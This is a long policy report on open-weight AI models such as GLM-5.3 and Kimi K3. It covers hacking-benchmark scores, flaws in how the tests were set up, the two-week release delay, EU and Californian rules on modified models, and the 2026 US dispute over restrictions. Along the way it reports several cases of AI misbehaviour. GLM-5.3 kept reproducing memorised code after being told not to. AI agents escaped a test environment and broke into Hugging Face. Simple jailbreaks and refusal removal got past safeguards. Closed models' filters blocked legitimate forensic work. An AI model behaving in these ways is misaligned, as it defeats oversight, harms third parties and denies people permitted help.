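Japan's AI Safety Institute published its first comparison on 2 October and concluded that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open models only to a limited extent. It had tested GLM-5.2, although GLM-5.3 was already public. When it later tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, the model scored 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2.

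The institute checked its records and found that on 32 of the 41 tasks GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything for grading. The staff changed three settings that control how the testing software handles the model's written reasoning, and ran the tests again. The results come from 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report:

| Model | First score, out of 16 | Later score, out of 16 | Flaws on which it reached the highest level |
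|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.61 | 8.34 | 8 of 41 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.80 | 3.37 | 0 of 41 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | Not retested | 1 of 41 |

Without that check, the institute would have reported that GLM-5.3 was worse at hacking than its predecessor. The institute could not say which of the three settings caused the difference. The comparison with Opus 4.8 may also favour GLM-5.3, because only the two GLM models used the new settings.

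A faulty set-up is less likely to explain Kimi K3's low score, because Z.ai tested the model separately and got an ExploitBench score of about 32%, almost the same as the two governments did.

High scores can also mislead. Irregular examined a different test, in which models look for flaws deliberately added to open-source code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code GLM-5.3 had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. In some of those runs, the memorised code only confirmed what the model had already found. The test's rules allowed models to use memorised code, but in separate tests GLM-5.3 kept reproducing it after Irregular had told it not to. Closed models also rely on memorised code.

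ExploitBench has the same weakness, because the software flaws it uses are public and descriptions of them may have been in the model's training data. This matters less to defenders than it seems, because an attacker doesn't need a model that can discover new flaws to break into a company that hasn't installed last year's fixes. Anthropic's sessions with previously unknown flaws are better evidence of the ability to discover them, though there were only a few sessions.

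Irregular also ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a different assessment, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Among closed models, Irregular had first seen progress like GLM-5.3's with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, more than eight months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Like AISI's results, this suggests that open models are further behind closed ones in sustained attacks than in writing single exploits.

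### Who did the testing

Z.ai and Anthropic are competitors, but both had reason to rate GLM-5.3 highly. Z.ai wanted customers to believe that its model rivalled Mythos. Anthropic sells closed models and wanted governments to test powerful open ones. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He has a similar commercial interest. CAISI is an American agency comparing American models with Chinese ones while the two countries are openly rivals, and Irregular's business is testing AI security.

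The British and Japanese institutes sell no competing model, although their missions give them a reason to report danger. The Japanese institute's figure of 8.34 out of 16 is the most useful check because it is close to Z.ai's own figure of about 8.70. CAISI's figure of about 9.8 is higher partly because CAISI kept the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute allowed one. The evaluators disagree much less about GLM-5.3's capabilities than about how governments should respond.

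### What the two-week delay achieved

Z.ai said it would use the two weeks to run security assessments and improve its safeguards. These included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. It also planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

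Screening and monitoring protect only Z.ai's own service. Refusals are part of the weights, but they gave little protection even before anyone removed them. The official version of GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks. In Anthropic's tests, it refused a plainly malicious request, but simple techniques got past its safeguards 64–100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude. CAISI found a similar pattern in GLM-5.2, which refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to develop exploits when the request looked like ordinary security work. Within days of GLM-5.3's release, other developers had published copies without the refusals.

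The delay added two weeks to the 129 days between 7 April and 14 August, lengthening defenders' head start by about 11%. How much that helped depends on what Z.ai's partners found and fixed in those two weeks. The company's published count of flaws does not show this, because it dates from the day of the announcement.

The delay may matter more as a precedent. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to Wagner's knowledge, no Chinese developer had previously cited safety publicly as its reason for delaying open weights. A pause before publication is also a developer's last chance to withhold the weights. Two weeks of testing could have led Z.ai to postpone the release further or cancel it. Tests in September would be too late for that, because hundreds of thousands of people might already have downloaded the model.

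### What restricting Mythos achieved

Project Glasswing had much longer, and its participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. If the software's owners repaired most of these before the end of August, attackers who downloaded GLM-5.3 had fewer vulnerabilities to exploit than they would have had in April.

The number of flaws found does not show how many were serious or how many were fixed. Automated searches produce many unimportant results. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that in the original CyberGym study, 759 program crashes yielded only nine previously unknown flaws that were confirmed after people checked them. The flaws in Anthropic's total may have been checked far more thoroughly, but maintainers still have to examine each report, write a fix and persuade users to install it.

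Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without Mythos, and that the security firm Aisle claimed its own system did better than Mythos in several tests. If that is right, the total overstates how much early access to Mythos helped defenders. GLM-5.3's scores would likewise overstate how much it helps attackers, who could also have used other tools. Building complete exploits is harder than finding flaws and less easily done with other tools, and Mythos Preview was well ahead of other models at it in the spring. It scored 57.2% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 21.4% for GLM-5.2.

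Z.ai objects that restricted access favours large organisations, when small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software also need strong tools. Much of the world's commercial software depends on code that these volunteers maintain, so the objection has some merit. But it is a clearer argument for wider access than for publishing the weights, because maintainers can benefit from a model without downloading it, as they would if they accepted Z.ai's own offer to scan open-source projects with a GLM model.

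Restricting Mythos may also have slowed rivals by making it harder to train on its outputs. Z.ai credits its own reinforcement learning for GLM-5.3's abilities. Outsiders cannot tell how long Z.ai would have needed if Mythos had been generally available.

### Attacks and defence with open models

In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which attackers had successfully used an open model to find software flaws automatically. There is now some evidence of attackers using open tools, but little detail. In August 2026 the security firm Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent is a model combined with software that lets it act, so an open-source agent may run on a closed model. The report came out before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

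GLM-5.3 needs about 750 gigabytes of memory at 8 bits per weight, so most users would have to run it through a host that could watch for abuse. This is one of the remaining controls on very large models, and account hijacking weakens it. Japan's AI Safety Institute cites reports that attackers took over a cloud account and ran an open-weight model on it. An attacker who does this gets the computing power without the operator knowing who they are.

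The best-documented case of defensive use is Hugging Face's. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from a test environment for ExploitGym and broke into Hugging Face's systems. To learn what the agents had done, the company needed to take apart their code. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the safeguards on advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, wrongly classified this work as an attempted attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead.

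The case shows a benefit of open weights during an emergency, when a company cannot wait for a developer to approve its request. But Hugging Face used the older, weaker model. It needed a capable model that would do the work, and it is unclear whether GLM-5.3's extra skill at writing exploits would have helped. Companies that signed a public letter in July defending open weights argued more broadly that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use.

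Z.ai's other evidence of a benefit to defenders is its own search for flaws. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, some of them about 40 years old. SC Media describes 1,097 as medium to high severity, while Axios describes more than 1,000 as critical and high. The difference matters to maintainers, who usually fix the most dangerous flaws first. Z.ai did this work before publishing GLM-5.3's weights, so the results are evidence of what the model can do for defenders but not of what open weights add.

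### What outsiders cannot see

Some of the most detailed accounts of criminals using AI concern closed models, mainly because their developers can see what users ask. Anthropic has described how hackers used Claude in an espionage campaign. Z.ai can't see what people ask GLM-5.3 when they run it themselves. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that privately run models could change many parts of the criminal economy at once, from breaking into networks to staying inside them. If Saxe is right, public reports would understate the change. But the lack of reports could equally mean that attackers have barely adopted these models, or that they get most of what they need from closed ones.

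An early snapshot of GLM-5.3's page recorded 410,074 downloads in a month, along with three fine-tunes and 37 quantized copies. These figures do not distinguish a bank's security team from a criminal group. Investigators who recover an exploit usually cannot tell from the code which model, if any, wrote it.

Prevented break-ins are just as hard to count, because nobody knows which flaws attackers would have found if Glasswing participants had not repaired them. If reported break-ins rise, the cause may be GLM-5.3, a closed model, better criminal organisation or better reporting. If they stay level, the model may have added little, or defenders may have made good use of the delay.

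Japan's AI Safety Institute suggests a way for companies to decide which software flaws to fix first without knowing what attackers are doing. Security teams already rank flaws by severity and by whether anyone has exploited them. The institute proposes that they also consider what AI models can do with each flaw in tests, after checking that the company uses the affected software and has not yet patched it. It warns against postponing a repair just because a model failed at the task, since attackers can give a model different tools and instructions. The institute has not yet tested whether the method leads to better decisions.

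## Who answers for a modified model: European, Californian and US federal rules

Within days of GLM-5.3's release, other developers published copies that no longer refused malicious requests. If someone used one of those copies in an attack, criminal law would apply to the attacker. It is less clear what the law should require of the person who modified the model, or of Z.ai, which published the original. The European Union treats a modifier as responsible for a model only after a very large change. California's legislature voted in 2024 to keep the original developer responsible for most modified copies, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The US federal government has no general rule about modified models. In 2026 it used export controls to restrict two closed models, but these are hard to apply to weights anyone can download.

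### What the EU asks of open models

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops it and supplies it in the EU under their own name. Under the rough test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model counts if its training took more than 10^23 operations (single additions or multiplications) and it generates language, or images or video from text. Evo 2 generates DNA sequences, so it probably falls outside these rules however much computing its training took.

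Providers must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Those based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Open-source providers need not supply the documentation or appoint a representative, but they must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the summary, because published weights reveal little about the data used to train them.

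To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and instructions for use, under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model for free. The original LLaMA's noncommercial licence would fail this test, as would a licence that requires extra permission above a certain number of users. A developer may still forbid some dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate.

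The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Providers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, though protection from theft achieves little once the weights are public.

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) treats exemptions of this kind as an incentive. In the paper's model, one company decides how open to make its AI and pays a penalty if it falls short of the regulator's definition of open source. A second company then decides how much to invest in fine-tuning. Without regulation, the first company tends to keep a stronger model closed, because it can charge for access. Under the AI Act, the exemption provides no added incentive to open the most heavily trained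 models, because they cannot qualify for it.

### The one-third rule

The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. The Commission's guidelines, issued in July 2025, supply a test: the modification must use more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. A common approximation for the computing is

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

because training takes about two operations per weight to process each token and four more to work out the corrections. Suppose a model has 405 billion weights and took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, roughly the figures for the largest Llama 3 model. Someone fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens.

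- The threshold is 3.8 × 10^25 ÷ 3, or about 1.3 × 10^25 operations.
- The fine-tuning takes 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^6), or about 2.4 × 10^20 operations.
- The threshold is therefore about 52,000 times as large as the fine-tuning run.

To cross the threshold, the modifier would need to train on about 5.2 trillion tokens. The examples DeepSeek used to distil R1 total about 4.3 billion tokens, so one pass through all of them would be less than a thousandth of that. If the original model has systemic risk and the modifier can neither learn nor estimate how much computing it took, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 floating-point operations. The 100-million-token run would still use only about 1/14,000 of that amount.

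Almost every derivative in the earlier sections therefore falls far below the threshold. Abliteration requires no training, adapters need very little, and even distillation from R1 took little computing relative to the ability it added. The amount of computing is a poor measure of how much more dangerous a model became, though it is a reasonable measure of how much work the modifier did.

The test also seems to apply to each modifier separately. If four people in turn each added a fifth of the original model's training, the final version would have 80% more training than the original, but none of them would become a provider. When models are merged, the Commission counts the training behind all the merged weights towards the new model's total. If that training also counts as part of the modification, a hobbyist could become a provider by combining two large models on one computer.

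The European Commission treats everything the original developer does after the first large training run as work on the same model, so Z.ai would remain responsible for the jump in hacking ability between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. An outsider who achieved the same jump with less than a third of the computing power used to train the original model would not normally become a provider.

To make the modifier a provider, a modification must significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the compute used is only an indicator of such a change. In theory, the European Commission could therefore decide that a modification that used little compute was dangerous enough to qualify. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it equates with crossing the one-third compute threshold.

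### Who is responsible below the line

If the original model has systemic risk, its provider must keep assessing that risk while the model is in use. The Commission justifies the one-third line partly by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk. This implies that the provider should foresee at least some of the smaller ones, such as refusal removal. If the original model does not have systemic risk, these rules don't require anyone to assess what its derivatives might do.

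Other rules can still apply to the modifier, including the EU's ban on nudification systems. Someone who builds a fine-tuned model into a product for screening job applicants will have duties under the Act's rules on high-risk systems, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed those rules until 2 December 2027.

The main argument for sparing small modifiers is that there are so many of them. Requiring documentation for every derivative on Hugging Face would burden students and small companies and give regulators more documents than they could review. A criminal who had removed a model's refusals would be unlikely to submit any. Many hobbyists may already be outside the rules, because the Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity. Even modifiers who are covered usually have to document only their changes.

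This is a good argument against demanding paperwork from everyone, but it doesn't show that the amount of computing used should determine who is exempt. A rule based on the purpose of a modification, like Britain's offence concerning generators of child sexual abuse images, can cover an adapter of any size without affecting other fine-tuners.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, run its own tests, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a recall, which would have little effect on copies that people had already downloaded. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests on 29 August. Some went to developers of advanced models and concerned security and monitoring.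 Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The one-third test is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold, and it may change the threshold as modifiers use more computing power.

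### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* applied to "covered models", which took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. The original developer's duties also extended to "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies, copies changed without fine-tuning, and copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. Abliteration would probably have counted as a change without fine-tuning, since the bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting weights by exposing a model to more data.

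Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model, according to JD Supra's *Proposed California AI Law SB 1047*. An earlier draft had a relative test like the EU's, set at a quarter of the original computing, as Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, indicates. The final version's fixed line would have mattered more as models grew:

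| Computing used to train the original | EU line for modifiers | SB 1047 line for modifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | None, as the bill would not have covered the model |
| Just over 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 10^27 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 |

For a model just large enough for California's bill to cover, the two thresholds are nearly the same. The main difference is in how the rules treat modifications below them. SB 1047 would have required the original developer to plan explicitly for other people's modifications in a written safety protocol, and to show that protocol to the state's attorney general on request. The developer could not have released a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

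Critics objected that no developer can foresee everything strangers will do with a model. They had good reason, because the bill's early wording defined hazardous capabilities to include ones that would appear only after fine-tuning or other changes, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. Meta, for example, could not have tested its Llama models for the effect of distillation from R1, which came later. The objection is strongest for open weights, which a developer cannot monitor or withdraw.

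Supporters replied that the final bill did not demand perfect foresight. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, emphasised that it required only reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law. Someone who suffered harm could not have won a case just by showing that a modified model had contributed to it. The guide also quotes the bill's version of the marginal-risk test, which excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in public sources. The duty to be able to shut a model down covered only copies in the developer's control, so it did not make open release impossible.

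The reply is convincing for modifications that are already common. By 2026 any careful developer would expect someone to remove a model's refusals within days, and OpenAI's work on gpt-oss shows that a developer can test a hostile fine-tune before release. The reply is less convincing for improvements that depend on later models or methods. After a disaster, courts would have had to decide which of these improvements the developer should have anticipated. That uncertainty might have led some companies to keep their weights private even when the real risk was low.

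Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so no court ever had to rule on it. The following year, California enacted a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks but does not include SB 1047's rule on derivative models.

### NTIA's advice to monitor

In July 2024, while California was still debating its bill, NTIA advised the federal government not to restrict open weights for the time being. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for future models. It recommended that the government collect evidence about risks, compare it with thresholds for action, and be ready to intervene if a model crossed one.

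NTIA did not want its marginal-risk test to excuse careless releases, and warned that distributing an unsafe model is not wise just because another one already exists. It also observed that restrictions work best before weights are widely available. This is a problem for a policy of waiting for evidence, because weights can spread during the wait.

NTIA's report was advisory and created no duties for developers or modifiers. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order under which NTIA had written it. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 nevertheless resemble the monitoring NTIA had in mind. CAISI published both assessments after the weights were public, so they could inform defenders but not affect the release.

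### Export controls

In its last week, the Biden administration published a rule requiring licences to export the weights of certain advanced closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the rule excluded models whose weights were public. Chris McGuire, a former official, said in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Trump administration is not enforcing those controls.

The US Commerce Department introduced a different control on 12 June 2026, telling Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, even one inside the United States, access to the closed models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. Two weeks later the department allowed selected partners to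 use Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

Export rules were hard to apply even to closed models. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) explains that these rules have long covered software and non-public technical data, but that officials designed them for separate transfers of an identifiable item. When someone abroad queries a model in an American data centre, it is unclear whether the export is the weights, the answer or the ability to get answers.

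When weights are published, it is easier to say what crosses the border, because a download is a file, but much harder to stop it. Export rules generally don't cover published material, and the developer has no service to switch off. NTIA gives the example of the French company Mistral, which released a model by torrent, so there was no central operator that a government could order to stop distributing it. A government could require a licence before publication, but the developer would then have to check who each recipient was. As Just Security argues, that would end open access while doing little about misuse inside the country. A licence requirement might also be unconstitutional. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether weights are speech, and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections in case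 they are.

American export rules also have little effect on models produced in other countries. The National Law Review reports that roughly 40% of new derivatives on Hugging Face are based on Alibaba's Qwen models. In the summer of 2026, some US officials nevertheless suggested export controls on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Since the weights come from abroad, any effective measure would probably have to restrict what American companies do with them. The next section covers the dispute that followed.

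Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Plausible chokepoints include advanced chips and the closed models that foreign developers might distil. The June order may have been partly an attempt to prevent such distillation. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group would copy Mythos this way, but Anthropic said the government had never raised the issue.

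China's government can also stop its companies from publishing models. In October 2026 it proposed new export controls that might cover open models. Such a rule could keep a successor to GLM-5.3 from reaching the public. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets the proposal as a sign that Beijing can cut off the supply of open models, not that it is about to.

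## The 2026 dispute over restricting open weights

In July 2026, three months before China proposed its export controls, reports that the Trump administration might restrict Chinese open-weight models set off a public dispute among American AI companies. An industry letter of 24 July urged the government not to restrict open weights. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic had not signed, replied three days later. Amodei also opposed a ban, but the two sides disagreed about whether the law should require tests of capable models before release, and whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers.

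### From Kimi K3 to the letter

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, the model has 2.8 trillion weights, scored near the top of industry benchmarks and was priced far below its competitors.

Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the model had revived an earlier effort inside the administration. In 2025 officials had considered putting several Chinese developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would have barred Americans from accessing their models without a licence. They had also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if the companies guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues stopped these plans because they feared they would slow innovation, but some of those colleagues had since left.

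Senior officials now discussed sanctions, as well as a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, summarising New York Times reporting. A ban that covered hosting would have affected Kimi K3 more than most open models. Even at 4 bits per weight, the model takes up about 1,400 gigabytes, so most American users need a company to host it. Criminals could still have run it on machines rented abroad.

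The White House did not object to open weights in general. Michael Kratsios, its science adviser, defended open development and ordinary distillation but accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Claude Fable, Axios reported. OpenAI's Greg Brockman thought it was too early to tell whether Chinese developers had also distilled OpenAI's models.

More than 200 startups wrote to the administration on 22 July to oppose a ban, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. Another letter followed on 24 July, initially signed by 25 companies. Google and OpenAI added their names over the weekend, and Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August in *Open letters about AI development*.

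### What the letter and the reply asked for

The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open weights to the open-source software that runs most of the internet. It argues that open weights let hospitals, farms and small companies use advanced AI without depending on one supplier. It concedes that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The signatories still ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions and to invest in shared datasets, evaluation tools and access to computing.

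In the reply, which Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, because criminals are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses.

| Issue | Industry letter | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on open weights | Opposes | Opposes |
| Testing before release | Supports evaluation, but does not ask for a legal requirement | Wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed |
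| Distillation | Defends the technique and wants targeted rules against unlawful copying | Wants action against industrial-scale copying |
| Chip sales to China | Does not mention them | Opposes sales of powerful chips and wants a crackdown on smuggling |
| Wide access to capable models | Says it strengthens defence | Thinks it at least as likely to help attackers more |

Mandatory testing could still work much like a ban for the most capable open models. Suppose a model can write dangerous exploits, and testers examine it with its refusals removed. The developer of a closed model can respond that it monitors requests and closes accounts. The developer of an open model cannot, so the open model might fail even if a closed model with identical weights passed. Amodei says tests should decide whether open models pose extra risk, but does not say what should happen to one that fails.

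In the August 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander noted the same ambiguity. Anthropic supports open models without dangerous capabilities, but the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

The letter also has a gap. It ties protections to "real and demonstrated harms", a reasonable standard for a product that its maker can recall. But a developer can't recall open weights, so a restriction justified by a demonstrated harm could not reach the model that caused it.

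### Commercial motives

Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, and both were preparing to go public. Free competitors could force them to cut prices. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia sells chips, so it gains from every additional model people run.

David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. One source told Axios that every three to five months, these developers or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight" that was mostly about money and market power.

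Amodei replied that a ban would protect Anthropic from competition, but that this had never been his goal. That answers the charge about a ban, but compulsory testing can also favour large companies, which can more easily afford it. Amodei would, however, exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

A simple profit motive doesn't explain OpenAI's conduct. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI was warning policymakers about powerful open models, and within days the company signed the letter. It also publishes its own open models.

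Motives are a reason to check a claim carefully, but they don't prove it false. Each side's concessions deserve extra weight because they were inconvenient to make. The signatories admitted that nobody can reliably trace modified models, and Amodei agreed that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control.

### When publication favours defence

The letter argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to test such claims. They wrote after the argument over GPT-2, in which both OpenAI and its critics had borrowed their reasoning from computer security. Researchers in that field usually publish software flaws after giving the maker time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the same practice would suit AI, and suggested asking:

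1. Would attackers have obtained the knowledge anyway?
2. Can they use it? The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it.
3. Will publication bring in defenders who did not already know about the problem?
4. Does an effective defence exist, and how quickly can it reach everyone who needs it?

Software flaws are a favorable case on these questions. Attackers can often find a flaw for themselves, programmers can usually write a complete fix within weeks, and many computers install it automatically. Locks are an unfavorable case because they can be much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. Some viruses are worse still because there may be no vaccine.

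The same reasoning applies to a model that helps with many attacks. If defenders get access before the public does,

weeks exposed = weeks the defence takes − weeks of head start

Alexander puts the gap between closed and open models at about six months, or 26 weeks. The 18-week software repair described in the GLM-5.3 section would finish eight weeks before open models caught up. A vaccine that took two years to develop and distribute would leave people exposed for 78 weeks.

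Amodei's objection centres on this contrast. He fears that capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for COVID-19 vaccines. He presents this as a worry that tests need to settle.

The contrast between hacking and biology is less clear than the arithmetic implies. Some hospital and factory equipment is hard to update, and each stronger model may find flaws that the previous one missed. Besides vaccines, Tse and colleagues mention mandatory checks on DNA orders, which governments could introduce before anyone releases a dangerous model. The case for restricting open release is stronger for biology than for hacking, but it depends on how much practical help models give and how well such checks work.

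Nvidia argues that defenders lose time in an emergency if they can't run advanced AI on their own machines, and Hugging Face's experience in July supports this. This is a good reason for defenders to have weights, but it does not show that publishing them for everyone helps defence on balance, because attackers can download them too.

### Whether openness improves safeguards

The signatories also argue that outsiders can find and help fix a model's flaws, as they do with open-source software. Outsiders are certainly good at finding flaws, and much of the research on refusal removal and data filtering required direct access to weights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

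Fixing the flaws is harder because a correction to the original weights does not reach existing copies and derivatives. A fix also depends on the developer. In 2026 the security firm Mindgard spent a week getting an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.6, to abandon its restrictions. Mindgard reported the problem to Moonshot but had received no answer when CBS News described the case.

Openness therefore seems to improve general knowledge about safeguards more than it improves the safeguards on any particular released model. Developers of closed models can also use that knowledge, and can apply it to all their customers at once. The signatories are right, however, that closed models are not safe by default. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own models.

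### Concentration of power

The letter warns that relying on a few closed models would give a few providers control of critical technology and create single points of failure. Such a failure had already occurred in June, when a government order led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone. A company running downloaded weights could have kept using its model.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that restrictions on open models currently threaten innovation and liberty more than the models threaten security. In its view, a variety of models makes it harder for a government to interfere with access to information. It wants policy to address cybersecurity in general without favouring open or closed models. But this position gives little weight to the main practical difference between them, which is that the developer of an open model cannot stop someone who misuses it.

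Alexander has some sympathy with the liberty argument. He writes that only open weights can make an AI truly its user's property, and that without them people may become "corporate serfs" in an economy built on AI. He thinks people could avoid that outcome without open weights, but they would have fewer ways to do it, and those would be harder.

Open weights let people keep using models that have already been released, but give them little influence over future ones. Most makers of derivatives depend on the few companies that can afford to train large base models, and those companies can stop releasing weights. Users of very large models also depend on hardware owners, although they can usually choose among several hosts.

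Amodei mainly fears a different concentration of power, in which an authoritarian government builds more powerful models than the United States has and uses them for permanent military superiority or repression. He points out that this danger doesn't depend on whether models are open, since such a government could keep its best one secret. His concern supports chip controls, but it doesn't answer the letter's complaint, because a few companies could still dominate AI in a country that stayed ahead.

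### Waiting for a warning

Releasing a model's weights by mistake is permanent, though the added harm may shrink as equivalent models appear, whereas delaying a release by mistake deprives researchers and businesses of some months of use. The developer of an open model also misses signs of misuse that the operator of a closed model can act on. In 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It banned and reported the accounts and strengthened its safeguards, according to CBS News.

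Alexander nevertheless opposes a ban for now. He expects open weights to be unsustainable in the long run, but argues that governments rarely prepare for disasters and react strongly after small ones. He thinks AI-assisted crime will probably worsen gradually, so a limited attack, which he calls a "foreshock", would prompt a ban before anything much larger happened. He concludes that safety advocates should save their political influence for dangers that may come without warning, such as a superintelligent AI that hides its intentions until it is ready to take over.

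The argument works well for hacking, because attacks happen every day and victims would notice a large increase. Biological attacks are much rarer. Alexander acknowledges that nobody might attempt one between the time AI makes such attacks slightly more effective and the time it makes them vastly more effective. If attempts happen at random,

chance of no warning = exp(−attempts per year × length of the interval in years)

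If the interval lasts one year and there is an average of one attempt every two years, there is about a 61% chance that no attempt occurs. With four attempts a year, the chance falls to about 2%. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier, which would make a warning more likely. But investigators would also have to discover that the attacker had used AI.

Even after a clear warning, a ban could not recall the model used in the first attack. Alexander assumes that people can use an open model but not improve it, but the distilled versions of R1 show that outsiders can greatly improve one at particular tasks.

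### When other countries keep publishing

If American developers stopped publishing weights, people could build on Chinese models instead, as many already do. If the United States barred its companies from using Chinese models, everyone else could still download them. Either measure alone would probably inconvenience legitimate users more than attackers.

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask what they would want the whole field to do, rather than justify publication by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. This would avoid the ratchet described in the gpt-oss section. Governments can use this advice better than a single company can, because they can negotiate rules that cover many developers at once.

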